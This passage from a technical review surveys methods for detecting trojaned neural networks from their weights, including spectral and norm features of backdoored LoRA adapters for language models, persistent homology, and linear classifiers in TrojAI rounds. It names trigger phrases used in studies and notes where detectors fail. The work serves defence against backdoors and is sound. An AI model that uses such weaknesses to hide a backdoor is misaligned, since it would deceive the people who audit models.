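| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
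| Object detection, February 2023 | | | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 0.98 | | |

SRI suspected that the histograms held too little information or that ignoring layer order was a mistake. Eigenvalue histograms are especially crude for small layers. A layer with 50 neurons has at most 50 singular values, so at least half of the 100 bins are empty. A slight change can also move a value into the next bin.

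Ignoring layer order can lose information too. If clean networks had a narrow weight distribution in layer 1 and a wide one in layer 2, and trojaned networks had the reverse, a classifier that ignores order would receive the same input for both. ICSI scored much higher on the PDF-malware round, but it used different features as well as a different classifier, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of layer order.

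SRI's histogram entries can't show how useful spectra are on their own, because each of them combined eigenvalue histograms with ordinary weight histograms.

For the gradient entries, SRI fed inputs with triggers into the model, computed how the loss would change with each weight, and made weight and eigenvalue histograms of these gradients. This raised the AUC considerably on two rounds, but it requires running the model on inputs with suitable triggers, so it no longer tests weights alone. On the February 2023 object-detection models, it did no better than guessing. SRI suggested two possible reasons, the variety of triggers mentioned earlier and inputs that did not activate the trojans. A classifier that examined which objects the model confused on triggered inputs reached an AUC of 0.76 on the same round.

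### Features from matrix factorisation

Other researchers decompose the weights of many networks together. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, first compressed each layer to 2,000 numbers so that layers of different sizes would have the same length. They did this by random projection, which multiplies the flattened weights by a random matrix. They then stacked each network's layers into a matrix and used principal component analysis to reduce it to a few rows that kept 90% of the variation.

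They then applied independent vector analysis, a method that neuroscientists use to compare brain scans. It finds components of each network that are statistically independent of each other but related to the corresponding components of the other networks. They used a random forest to classify the networks from these components.

The test included 450 small networks that recognise handwritten digits, half of them trojaned. All the trojaned ones had the same trojan, which made them classify a 0 as a 9 when the image had a white patch in the corner. With 400 networks for training and 50 for testing, the AUC was 0.91. The AUC was 0.89 on TrojAI object detectors, with 144 models for training and 144 for testing.

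Hossain and Oates (2024), in *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, added components from two related decompositions. The AUC rose to 0.98 on the digit networks and 0.97 on the object detectors. On the image classifiers from TrojAI's first round, it was 0.96, with a cross-entropy of 0.31, slightly better than the round's pass mark. K-Arm, a trigger-inversion method that searches each model for a trigger, had an AUC of 0.87 on the same models, whereas the random forest had learned from 1,000 labelled models from the same source as the test models.

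In every experiment, the training and test models came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method detects a new kind of trojan. The digit networks are the weakest evidence, because the classifier only had to recognise one trojan that appeared hundreds of times in its training data.

Random projection also makes the features depend on neuron order again, because reordering a layer's neurons changes its flattened weights and so generally changes the 2,000 projected numbers. The projection roughly preserves the overall size of the weights, which the classifier could be partly using. Because the published algorithm decomposes all the networks jointly, a buyer with one new model might have to repeat the decomposition on that model and the reference models together.

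Armstrong, Hartley and colleagues (2023) tried a similar approach in *Trojan AI Detection*, a student project in San Diego. They reduced each layer with non-linear principal component analysis, extracted independent components and trained boosted trees. The detector classified about 84% of TrojAI models correctly and took two seconds per model. *TEN-GUARD* (2024) applies the same kind of decomposition to a network's activations instead of its weights, so it requires running inputs through the network.

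### Spectra of the Hessian

Some detectors use the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. These eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in different directions, and a trojan might change them. A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so detectors can only estimate part of its spectrum. They also need data to compute the loss. Reese and colleagues write that such methods have helped in trojan-detection competitions, but give no separate scores for these methods.

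### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuned language models are an easier case for spectral methods because many developers publish only what they changed. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the original model's weights and trains a small update for selected matrices. Each update is the product of a matrix B with r columns and a matrix A with r rows. If r = 16, the update has at most 16 non-zero singular values, even if it applies to a matrix with thousands of rows. Developers share these updates as files called adapters. A buyer who examines an adapter doesn't have to find the trojan among the original model's weights, but the trojan is still mixed with what the adapter learned for its ordinary task.

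Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a trojan to concentrate an update in a few directions. They computed five statistics for the updates to each of the four attention matrices in one layer:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
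- the kurtosis of the update's entries

For singular values of 2, 2, 2 and 2, the largest is 0.25 of their sum and the entropy is 1.39. For 8, 2, 1 and 1, the largest is 0.67 of the sum and the entropy falls to 0.98. A logistic regression combined the resulting 20 numbers into a score.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters per model. They tested each detector on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new trojaned ones, and all three detectors classified every adapter correctly. Because each test included only 50 clean adapters, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

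The test adapters were new, but they were poisoned with the same two triggers as the training adapters, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and at the same rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The clean test adapters also came from four datasets already represented in the detector's training set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues varied the rank and the layer and measured how well clean and poisoned adapters separated at each setting, but they don't report testing a detector trained at one setting on adapters from another. For future work, they list stronger shifts between training and test adapters, and attackers who know the method.

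The paper's benchmark table lists the datasets used to train the clean adapters but not those used to train the trojaned ones. If the trojaned adapters were trained on a different mix of tasks, the detector could have partly learned to recognise the task.

One experiment on the Llama adapters does connect the signal to the trojan. It translated the strongest output pattern of one update into words and recorded the rank of the attacker's output, a variant of "HACK", among the top 20, with 21 meaning that it was absent. The average rank was 21.0 for clean adapters, 9.59 at a poisoning rate of 3% and 4.75 at 5%, so the strongest pattern often pointed towards the attacker's output. At 1% the average was 20.35, so the word was usually absent. The detector still caught every such adapter in the test, so it must have relied on something else in those cases.

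The best single feature also differed between base models. For Llama it was kurtosis, a non-spectral statistic, with an average AUC of 0.98. The Frobenius norm did worst on all three models, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61.

### A second study finds norms instead

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found almost the reverse. The adapters trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to override a system's instructions. The trojaned adapters made it classify prompts as harmless when they began with a reference to a particular internet standard. Lelle compared four clean adapters with 30 trojaned ones and trained all of them for 200 steps, so training length can't explain the differences.

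| Feature | AUC, 1.5-billion-parameter model | AUC, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in norm between updates | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Average norm of updates outside attention | 0.992 | 0.697 |
| Average entropy of updates outside attention | 0.917 | 0.658 |
| Average entropy of all updates | 0.808 | 0.658 |

Several other measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64 on the smaller model, and Lelle concluded that the results decisively reject the idea of a dominant singular direction. That conclusion is too strong, because entropy was lower in the trojaned adapters, as the idea predicts, and an AUC of 0.917 is well above chance. The results show that norms separated these adapters better.

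The perfect AUC is unlikely to be luck, even though Lelle tried 19 features. The threshold is much less certain because it is based on four clean adapters. The lowest trojaned value exceeded the highest clean value by only about one standard deviation of the clean values, so a few more clean adapters could easily have produced a false alarm.

On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, no feature exceeded 0.70. Lelle compared four clean adapters with 19 trojaned ones and found that the random seed affected the norms more than poisoning did. The seed set the adapter's starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of poisoned examples. Some of these trojans barely worked, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the larger model. But three adapters, each with 15 poisoned examples in its training data, had an average attack success rate of 96% and the same average variation in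 norm as the clean adapters.

Norms still separated clean from trojaned adapters when the rank changed from 16 to 8 or 32, but the threshold calibrated at rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A buyer can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a matching threshold, but has to calibrate one for each rank.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the variation in norm fell to an AUC of 0.56, while the average norm reached 1.00. This test had only six adapters. If three were clean, a useless feature would have a one-in-ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, so a perfect score from one of 19 features is weak evidence.

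The choice of clean adapters probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task with the same settings, so even a 2% or 3% increase in norm stood out on the smaller model. Those used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from eight datasets, which probably produced much larger differences in norm. Their trojans also produced a fixed word, which a single strong pattern can encode easily, while Lelle's reversed a classification.

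## Topological summaries of how neurons are connected

Singular values describe one layer at a time, so they can't show whether a neuron near the input is closely linked to one near the output. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, looked for such links across whole image classifiers. They ran images through each network, measured which neurons became active together, and summarised the pattern with persistent homology, a topological method that tracks how separate pieces join and how loops form and close.

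Their method needs input images as well as a model, because it measures correlations between activations, which depend on both the weights and the images.

### Persistent homology on four neurons

The distance between two neurons is defined as one minus the correlation of their activations, so neurons that always rise and fall together are at distance 0. Suppose four neurons sit at the corners of a square. Neighbouring corners have a correlation of 0.8, and so a distance of 0.2, while opposite corners have a correlation of 0.7 and a distance of 0.3.

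Persistent homology raises a threshold from 0 and connects every pair of neurons whose distance is within the threshold. Whenever three neurons are all connected to each other, it fills in the triangle between them. This sequence of growing shapes is called the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

| Threshold | Connections | Separate pieces | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | None | 4 | 0 |
| From 0.2 to just under 0.3 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
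| 0.3 and above | The sides and both diagonals | 1 | 0 |

At 0.2, the four neurons merge into one piece, and their connections form a loop around an empty square. At 0.3, the diagonals split the square into triangles, which fill in the loop.

Each piece or loop has a birth, the threshold at which it appears, and a death, the threshold at which it disappears. All four pieces are born at 0. Three die at 0.2, when they merge into the fourth, which never dies. The loop is born at 0.2 and dies at 0.3, so its persistence, death minus birth, is 0.1. A persistence diagram plots every piece and loop as a point with its birth and death as coordinates. Points with low persistence are often noise. If the diagonals had a distance of 0.21, the loop's persistence would be only 0.01, and a small error in the measured correlations could remove it.

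Different networks produce diagrams with different numbers of points, so an ordinary classifier can't use them directly. Researchers reduce each diagram to a fixed-length list of numbers, such as the average death of the pieces (0.2 in the example), the highest persistence of any loop (0.1) and the average midpoint between a loop's birth and death (0.25).

For a fixed set of images, reordering the neurons doesn't change these numbers. Neither does rescaling a ReLU neuron, because multiplying its activations by a positive number leaves its correlations unchanged. This is an advantage over norms and singular values.

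### From a few images to twelve features

Zheng and colleagues assume that the buyer has a few clean images for each model. To get more inputs, they repeatedly copy an image and change one randomly chosen pixel to a random value. They run the copies through the network and record every neuron's activation on each one. Then they compute the Pearson correlation for every pair of neurons, including pairs in different layers, convert the correlations to distances, and apply persistent homology. Twelve numbers from the persistence diagrams go into a small neural network, which they train on models known to be clean or trojaned.

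Under this distance, neurons with a strong negative correlation count as unconnected. If one neuron always becomes inactive when another becomes active, their correlation is close to −1 and their distance is close to 2, the highest possible value. A trojan that mainly suppresses neurons could therefore have little effect on the diagrams.

These summaries take more computation than most weight statistics. One set of timings used 1,496 neurons per network, which gives 1.1 million pairs and 557 million possible triangles. On one processor core, the main step took 28 seconds on average and about two minutes for the largest cases. Doubling the number of neurons would multiply the number of possible triangles by about eight.

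The artificial inputs are also a weak substitute for real ones, because a thousand copies of a photograph that differ in one pixel are nearly identical. Zheng and colleagues prove that the measured persistence diagram approaches the true one as the number of inputs grows, but the proof assumes independent inputs, so it doesn't cover the perturbed copies.

### A short cut between shallow and deep layers

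A trojaned network is expected to contain short cuts, which are strong correlations between a neuron in an early layer and one in a late layer. Early layers can detect a trigger such as a small patch because it is a simple local pattern. The trojaned network's output depends on that detection, so some late neurons may become active together with the early ones that respond to the trigger. In the loops that Zheng and colleagues inspected, short cuts were common in trojaned networks but very rare in clean ones.

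They tested the idea on 70 clean and 70 trojaned ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Every network received the same poisoned training data, with and without the trigger. In the trojaned networks, pieces merged at a lower average distance, which means neurons were more strongly correlated with their closest partners. The most persistent loop also lasted longer. Both differences were significant at the 99% level in a t-test, which compares the averages of two groups.

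Neither result shows that the strong correlations cross many layers, so the researchers also measured the length of individual edges in layers. For each network, they took the 1,000 top-ranked edges that merged two pieces and the longest edge in each of the 500 most persistent loops. Both kinds of edge were longer on average in trojaned networks (p < 0.001 for the merging edges and p = 0.017 for the loop edges). But only about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks had notably long edges in their top loops, so such edges are not typical of these networks.

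The length tests used only images with the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have. With perturbed clean images, Zheng and colleagues still found significant differences in average death and loop persistence. This supports the detector but not necessarily the explanation, because neurons that respond to the trigger are unlikely to activate when it is absent. Random pixel changes might activate them slightly, or poisoned training might change correlations throughout the network. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

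### A loop that a trojan creates

Zheng and colleagues also prove, using networks with only eight hidden neurons, that a trojan can change a network's persistence diagram. The clean network's answer depends on the sign of the first input. The trigger changes the sign of the second input, and poisoned training reverses the correct answer when the trigger is present, so the trojaned network has to compare the signs of both inputs.

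Its first hidden layer has four neurons, one for each sign of each input. Each of the four neurons in the second layer activates for one combination of signs, such as "both positive". When all four combinations are equally likely, the correlations are as follows.

| Pair of neurons | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A first-layer neuron and a second-layer neuron it helps to activate | 0.58 | 0.42 |
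| First-layer neurons for different inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Two second-layer neurons | −0.33 | 1.33 |

At a threshold of 0.42, the eight neurons form a loop that alternates between the two layers. At 1, some connections cut across the loop and make it smaller. At 1.33, the second-layer neurons connect to each other and fill it in, so its persistence is about 0.91. The clean network has no loop because its neurons are all copies or exact opposites of each other.

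However, the trojaned network would be clean if its intended task were to determine whether two numbers have the same sign. It would still have the loop, because the loop comes from combining two features. The proof shows that a trojan can create a persistent loop, but a clean network can have one too.

### Results by dataset and architecture

For the main detection tests, Zheng and colleagues trained four sets of networks, half of them trojaned. The trigger was a small reversed lambda in a random corner of the image, and it made the trojaned networks classify images from one source class as one target class. The San Diego test of average weights was not designed to detect such source-specific trojans.

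They trained the classifier on 80% of the models and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. The table compares its AUC with that of a classifier using simpler features of the correlation matrix, and with the best of three existing detectors. The three detectors were Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger; DFTND, which compares a network's responses to clean and altered images; and ULP, which learns test images that trojaned models respond to differently from clean ones.

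| Data and architecture | Models | Simple correlation features | Best existing detector | Topological features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 140 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 120 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 120 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 120 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The clean and trojaned networks had the same average accuracy on clean images (99% on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10), so the detector can't have relied on a difference in average accuracy. But each test set contained only 24 or 28 models, and the trigger was the same mark in every trojaned model. Neural Cleanse was also at a disadvantage because it normally looks for universal triggers.

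Results were worse on models from TrojAI's first round, where triggers were random polygons. The topological detector had an AUC of 0.87 on ResNet-50 models and 0.69 on DenseNet-121 models, compared with 0.62 and 0.63 for ULP, the best of the existing detectors. On DenseNet-121 its accuracy was 62%, slightly below ULP's 63%. Zheng and colleagues did not report results for InceptionV3, the round's third architecture.

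This was also one of the easier competition rounds, because the models and triggers varied more in the next two (*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, 2020). Hossain and Oates later reached an AUC of 0.96 on first-round models with matrix factorisation, which uses only weights, although they divided the models differently.

### Do the loops matter?

The comparison with simple correlation features is the closest thing to an ablation, a test that removes part of a method to find out what it contributes. These features are the five largest singular values of the correlation matrix and its Frobenius norm after three cut-offs. Their lower AUCs suggest that the topological features measure more than how correlated the whole network is.

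But the comparison leaves out some obvious alternatives. In a network with 1,496 neurons, 1,495 pieces merge into another, at distances equal to the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that joins all the neurons. The average death of the pieces is therefore the average length of these edges. It depends mostly on each neuron's strongest correlations, whereas the Frobenius norm includes far more pairs and weights negative correlations as much as positive ones. A developer could average each neuron's highest correlation with any other neuron, without using topology. That baseline might work almost as well, but Zheng and colleagues don't report it.

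They also don't report separate AUCs for pieces and loops. If pieces alone gave the same result, the detector could skip the triangles, which account for nearly all the objects it processes.

### Neural persistence uses only the weights

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues had already applied persistent homology to a network's weights, without using any inputs, in *Neural Persistence* (2018). They wanted to measure how complex a network becomes during training and to decide when to stop training, not to find trojans.

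Their method treats each layer as a graph that connects its inputs to its neurons. It divides the absolute value of every weight by the largest in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1, and then adds connections from the strongest to the weakest. If w is the value at which a piece merges into another, the layer's neural persistence, with the usual choice of exponent, is

$$\sqrt{\sum (1-w)^2}$$

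where the sum runs over all merges. The result is then divided by its maximum for a layer of that size and averaged over the layers. Neural persistence counts only pieces. A single layer has no connections among its inputs or among its neurons, so it has no triangles that could fill in a loop.

In the two-neuron network from the first section, the hidden layer has rows (3, 4) and (8, −6). Dividing the absolute weights by 8 gives 0.375 and 0.5 for the first neuron and 1 and 0.75 for the second. The connections at 1, 0.75 and 0.5 join both inputs and both neurons into one piece, so the connection at 0.375 joins nodes that are already connected. Before the adjustment for size, neural persistence is √(0² + 0.25² + 0.5²), or about 0.56.

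Rescaling the first neuron by 2 changes its weights to (6, 8). The merges now happen at 1, 1 and 0.75, and neural persistence falls to 0.25, although the network still computes the same function. Dividing by the largest weight corrects for multiplying all the network's weights by one number, but not for rescaling individual neurons. Rescaling individual neurons doesn't affect correlations between activations.

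### Shuffling the weights

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, asked what this number actually measures. They found that it depends mainly on the variance of the weights and on whether the large ones are concentrated in a few rows or columns. Two small matrices show the effect of concentration:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

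Both contain four ones and five zeros, so their variances are equal. In the first, one of the four strong connections joins nodes that the other three have already connected, so two merges happen at 0 and the neural persistence is 1.41. In the second, all four strong connections merge separate pieces, so only one merge happens at 0 and the neural persistence is 1.

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether trained networks have such structure by randomly shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps their variance but destroys their arrangement. They used single-layer classifiers and fully connected networks with two to four layers, trained on MNIST and two similar image datasets.

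In the single-layer classifiers, neural persistence depended on how the weights were arranged, since shuffling them changed it considerably. Among unshuffled classifiers trained on the same dataset, the logarithm of the weight variance explained about 99% of the variation in neural persistence.

In the deeper networks, the first layer usually had measurable structure. Shuffling had a statistically significant effect there in 60 of 72 combinations of dataset and network design. It had no statistically significant effect in any later layer, where the changes were mostly below 0.02, about as large as those between training runs. In these later layers, neural persistence was roughly a measure of variance.

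Variance also worked about as well as neural persistence in practice. When Girrbach and colleagues used it instead to decide when to stop training, the networks trained for two more epochs on average and became slightly more accurate. Variance was similarly good at distinguishing networks trained with different settings.

A detector that already includes each layer's variance, as ICSI's does, would therefore probably gain little from the neural persistence of later layers. The experiments covered only small, fully connected networks, so convolutional layers could behave differently. A trojan could also create structure that ordinary training doesn't. But a claim that neural persistence detects trojans would need evidence that the signal disappears when the weights are shuffled, or that it improves on variance alone.

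These findings don't directly undermine Zheng and colleagues' detector, which uses correlations instead of weights and includes loops and links between distant layers. But its average death of pieces, like neural persistence, comes from a spanning tree, so it might also mostly measure something much simpler than topology.

### A measure that connects the layers

Girrbach and colleagues proposed deep graph persistence as a replacement. It standardises the weights in each layer to reduce the influence of variance, then assigns a strength to each pair of one network input and one output. A path's strength is that of its weakest weight, and a pair's strength is that of its strongest path. If one path has weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and another has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, their strengths are 0.2 and 0.5, so the pair's strength is 0.5.

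This comes closer to a weight-only version of the short-cut idea, because an unusually strong route from input to output could raise the strength of a pair. But the calculation ignores weight signs, so two strong paths that cancel each other still count as strong. Girrbach and colleagues found no relevant advantage over neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. A version that also uses activations was better at detecting corrupted images, but they tested neither version on trojans.

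### The Stony Brook entries in TrojAI

Several of the researchers behind the topological detector worked at Stony Brook University, a member of SRI's TrojAI team. Reese and colleagues report that the team TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU made many submissions to Round 4, an image-classification round, without getting close to the pass mark. They conclude that the team's strategy did not suit the task, but they don't say what the strategy was. SBU presumably stands for Stony Brook University, but the group also worked on other methods, so the result is not evidence against topological features.

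One of them, TopoTrigger, instead uses topology to search for the trigger, preferring candidates with few separate pieces because a real patch is usually compact. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) also distinguishes this use of topology from the analysis of neuron interactions. Reese and colleagues report that TopoTrigger significantly outperformed other published methods on Rounds 1 and 4, which makes it even harder to infer what the failed entries contained.

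SBU did better in Round 12, the PDF-malware round. Seventeen of its entries scored well enough to be included in a later analysis by the test team. Their average AUC was 0.887, the lowest of the ten teams in that analysis. Reese and colleagues again don't name the method. They describe Zheng and colleagues' detector elsewhere but give no competition score for it.

### Later work classifies inputs

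No one appears to have independently replicated the 2021 detector. More recent work has mostly used topology to recognise suspicious inputs rather than trojaned models. *TED++* (2025), for example, tracks how an input's representation changes from layer to layer and rejects inputs that behave abnormally. It needs at least two clean validation images per class. It could protect a model in use, but a buyer couldn't use it to decide whether to accept the model.

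Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied persistent homology to language models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. In their main analysis, they measured distances between prompts instead of neurons, using the model's internal representation of each prompt's last token. They compared normal prompts with prompts containing hidden instructions, and also examined models fine-tuned to conceal an ability until given a password. Attacked prompts were further apart and formed fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer.

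On the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, a classifier using these features perfectly separated normal prompts from those with hidden instructions at every layer tested. A simple linear classifier applied directly to the representations was 99.5% accurate at the first layer and 100% at the other four. Its task was harder, because it classified one prompt at a time, while each topological measurement combined 4,096 prompts of the same kind. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods can separate the two kinds of prompt and argue that topology helps describe how they differ. Their password experiment required prompts with and without the password, so a buyer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't make the same comparison.

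## Sorted weights, and weights compared with a shared starting checkpoint

Norms, spectra and persistence diagrams discard most of the information in a network's weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses every weight as a feature and tests whether a linear rule can separate clean networks from trojaned ones. The rule multiplies each weight by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Most of the team worked for Peraton, one of the TrojAI contractors.

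Huster and colleagues had first looked at norms, expecting trojaned models to have larger ones, on the same reasoning as CLP. On the ResNet models of Round 11, an image-classification round from 2022, the average Frobenius norm distinguished trojaned models from clean ones no better than chance. A random forest given each tensor's norm as a separate feature classified 64% of held-out models correctly, so the norms contained some information about the trojans, but they had no good explanation for this.

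### From millions of weights to 1,000

The detector needs a separate classifier for each architecture, because every model has to supply the same list of weights. It ignores tensors whose size varies between models, such as the final layer when models have different numbers of classes. The number of classes varied in Round 11, so the detector probably never used the final layer's raised target row, which the San Diego test checks for.

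In its basic form, the method has five steps:

1. Subtract the weights of the pre-trained model, or checkpoint, that the developer started from, if there is one.
2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
3. Fit a logistic regression to each tensor alone, measure its AUC on held-out training models, and keep the 25 best tensors.
4. Measure how well each single weight in those tensors separates the two groups, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.
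5. Fit a final logistic regression to those 1,000 numbers.

If x is the list of 1,000 numbers, the final classifier gives the model a trojan probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot x+b)}}$$

where training sets the coefficients a and the constant b. A penalty keeps the coefficients small, and Huster and colleagues chose its strength by repeatedly holding out 10% of the training models.

Step 3 stops very large tensors from crowding out small ones. A language model's embedding matrix might have 20 million weights and a normalisation layer only 64. Even if those 64 were more informative, the embedding matrix would have far more weights that seemed informative by chance.

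Some weights will separate trojaned from clean models by luck, which is an even bigger problem here than with ICSI's layer statistics. Round 11 had about 96 training models per architecture, and a ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million weights before its final layer. If all of those weights were independent and unrelated to whether a model was trojaned, the best 1,000 would still have AUCs above roughly 0.74 or below 0.26 on the training models. The selected weights' scores are therefore almost no evidence that the method works, and it has to be judged by the finished classifier's results on other models.

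### Subtracting the checkpoint

The subtraction alone changes nothing for a linear classifier, because it shifts every model's weights by the same amounts and the constant b can absorb the shift. It matters when division by the standard deviation follows, as a hypothetical tensor with four weights shows.

| | Weights | Change from checkpoint | Change divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
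| Checkpoint | 0.50, −0.30, 0.20, −0.40 | | |
| Model 1 | 0.51, −0.30, 0.18, −0.39 | 0.01, 0, −0.02, 0.01 | 0.82, 0, −1.63, 0.82 |
| Model 2 | 0.52, −0.30, 0.16, −0.38 | 0.02, 0, −0.04, 0.02 | 0.82, 0, −1.63, 0.82 |

Model 2 has moved twice as far from the checkpoint as model 1, but in the same direction. Dividing each model's change by its standard deviation makes the two changes identical, so the classifier receives only the pattern of the change. Dividing the raw weights in the same way would have left the difference between the models almost unchanged. The pre-trained values dominate both models' weights, so their standard deviations are nearly equal, at 0.366 and 0.364.

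This also removes differences between test models in how far fine-tuning moved each tensor. Some effects of longer training remain, because weights rarely keep moving in a straight line.

### When a position means something

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a neuron that responded to vertical edges in the checkpoint probably still does afterwards, and its weights are still in the same positions. If poisoning tends to increase one of those weights, the increase appears at the same position in every trojaned model.

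Because of permutation symmetry, networks that start from different random weights have no such common layout, so a classifier that uses fixed positions compares unrelated weights.

Reese and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of the loss landscape. Networks fine-tuned from one source tend to stay in the same basin, a region of similar weights with low error, while random starts lead to many different basins. They write that a common source made detection significantly easier, and that this was partly why TrojAI trained models from scratch whenever it could.

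The easier case is still realistic. Reese and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads the result under a similar name. A buyer who recognises the source can download the original and subtract its weights. However, the detector also needs dozens of other clean and trojaned models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, which the buyer is much less likely to have.

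### Sorting five weights

For networks without a common layout, Huster and colleagues flatten each tensor into a list and sort it, which keeps every value but discards its position. The third feature, for example, is then the third-smallest weight instead of the weight at position 3.

Suppose a layer has one input and five neurons, and a trojan raises the layer's largest weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows four networks that differ only in the order of their neurons and whether they have the trojan.

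| Network | Weights as stored | Weights sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.3, −0.1, 0.5, 0.0, −0.4 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Clean | −0.4, 0.5, 0.0, 0.3, −0.1 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Trojaned | 0.0, −0.1, 0.3, −0.4, 0.9 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.0, 0.3, 0.9 |
| Trojaned | 0.9, 0.0, −0.1, 0.3, −0.4 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.0, 0.3, 0.9 |

A threshold of 0.7 on the last value in each sorted list separates the clean networks from the trojaned ones, but no single position separates them when the weights are left in their stored order.

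A sorted list is a very detailed version of the histograms that other TrojAI teams used. It records every quantile exactly, including the minimum, median and maximum, so the classifier can use, for instance, the 990,000th smallest of a million weights if that is where the two groups differ.

Sorting can also remove information that perfectly separates trojaned models from clean ones. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.1 to the second weight of every trojaned model and to the fifth weight of every clean one. The stored changes are (0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) for the trojaned models and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1) for the clean ones. Sorting turns both into (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1).

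Huster and colleagues tried alternatives that keep more of the weights' arrangement, including using singular vectors, sorting along different dimensions, and aligning the neurons of different models before comparing them. None was reliably better than plain sorting.

### Scores on TrojAI's hidden tests

Huster and colleagues submitted seven versions of the detector to NIST's test server. The table gives AUCs for the most informative versions and for the best entry from any other method.

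| Version | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 13 | Round 14 | Round 15 | Round 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Without subtraction | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Without tensor selection | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| With sorting | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| With sorting, without subtraction | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
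| Best other method | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Rounds 10 and 13 covered object detection, Round 11 image classification, Round 15 question answering, and Rounds 14 and 16 reinforcement learning. One method, used without modification, got an AUC of at least 0.96 on four of these six rounds, while most competing teams tailored their detectors to each round. These scores can't result from the lucky weights described above because they come from hidden models.

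Subtracting the checkpoint raised the AUC by 0.06 in Round 10 and 0.07 in Round 15. It made no difference in the two reinforcement-learning rounds, even to the cross-entropy. This is expected, because those agents started from random weights and had no checkpoint to subtract.

Results were weaker on round 16. The AUC of 0.89 shows that the ranking was still useful, but the cross-entropy was 0.69, which is chance level, so the probabilities were not informative. Sorting the weights lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.87, which suggests that neuron order was not the obstacle.

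A shared checkpoint didn't guarantee success either. The Round 9 models all started from public checkpoints and covered three language tasks with three architectures each. With 210 training models, each of the nine classifiers had only about 23 to train on, and many of the classifiers did badly. After NIST released the test models, Huster and colleagues added them to the training set, which gave each classifier roughly 93 models. The average AUC on the holdout set was then 0.77, and the lowest was about 0.6. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, the detector did worse on RoBERTa than on the simpler Electra and DistilBERT, which fits the idea that spare capacity helps to hide a trojan.

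### The failure in Round 13

In Round 13 every version scored between 0.51 and 0.56. Another team reached 0.93 with a form of trigger inversion, and ICSI's layer statistics had scored 0.75. The basic method's cross-entropy was 1.14, so it often assigned high probability to the wrong class.

Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the training and test models, both in general distribution and in triggers. For Round 11, NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* states that the test models came from an "identical generating distribution", and the linear detector scored 0.99 there. The documentation for the failed round, NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, does not include this statement.

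Other explanations fit less well. Object detection alone doesn't explain the problem, because the method scored 0.96 on that task in Round 10. The small number of training models doesn't explain it either, because Rounds 13 and 15 both had about 40 for each architecture, and the AUC in Round 15 was 0.97.

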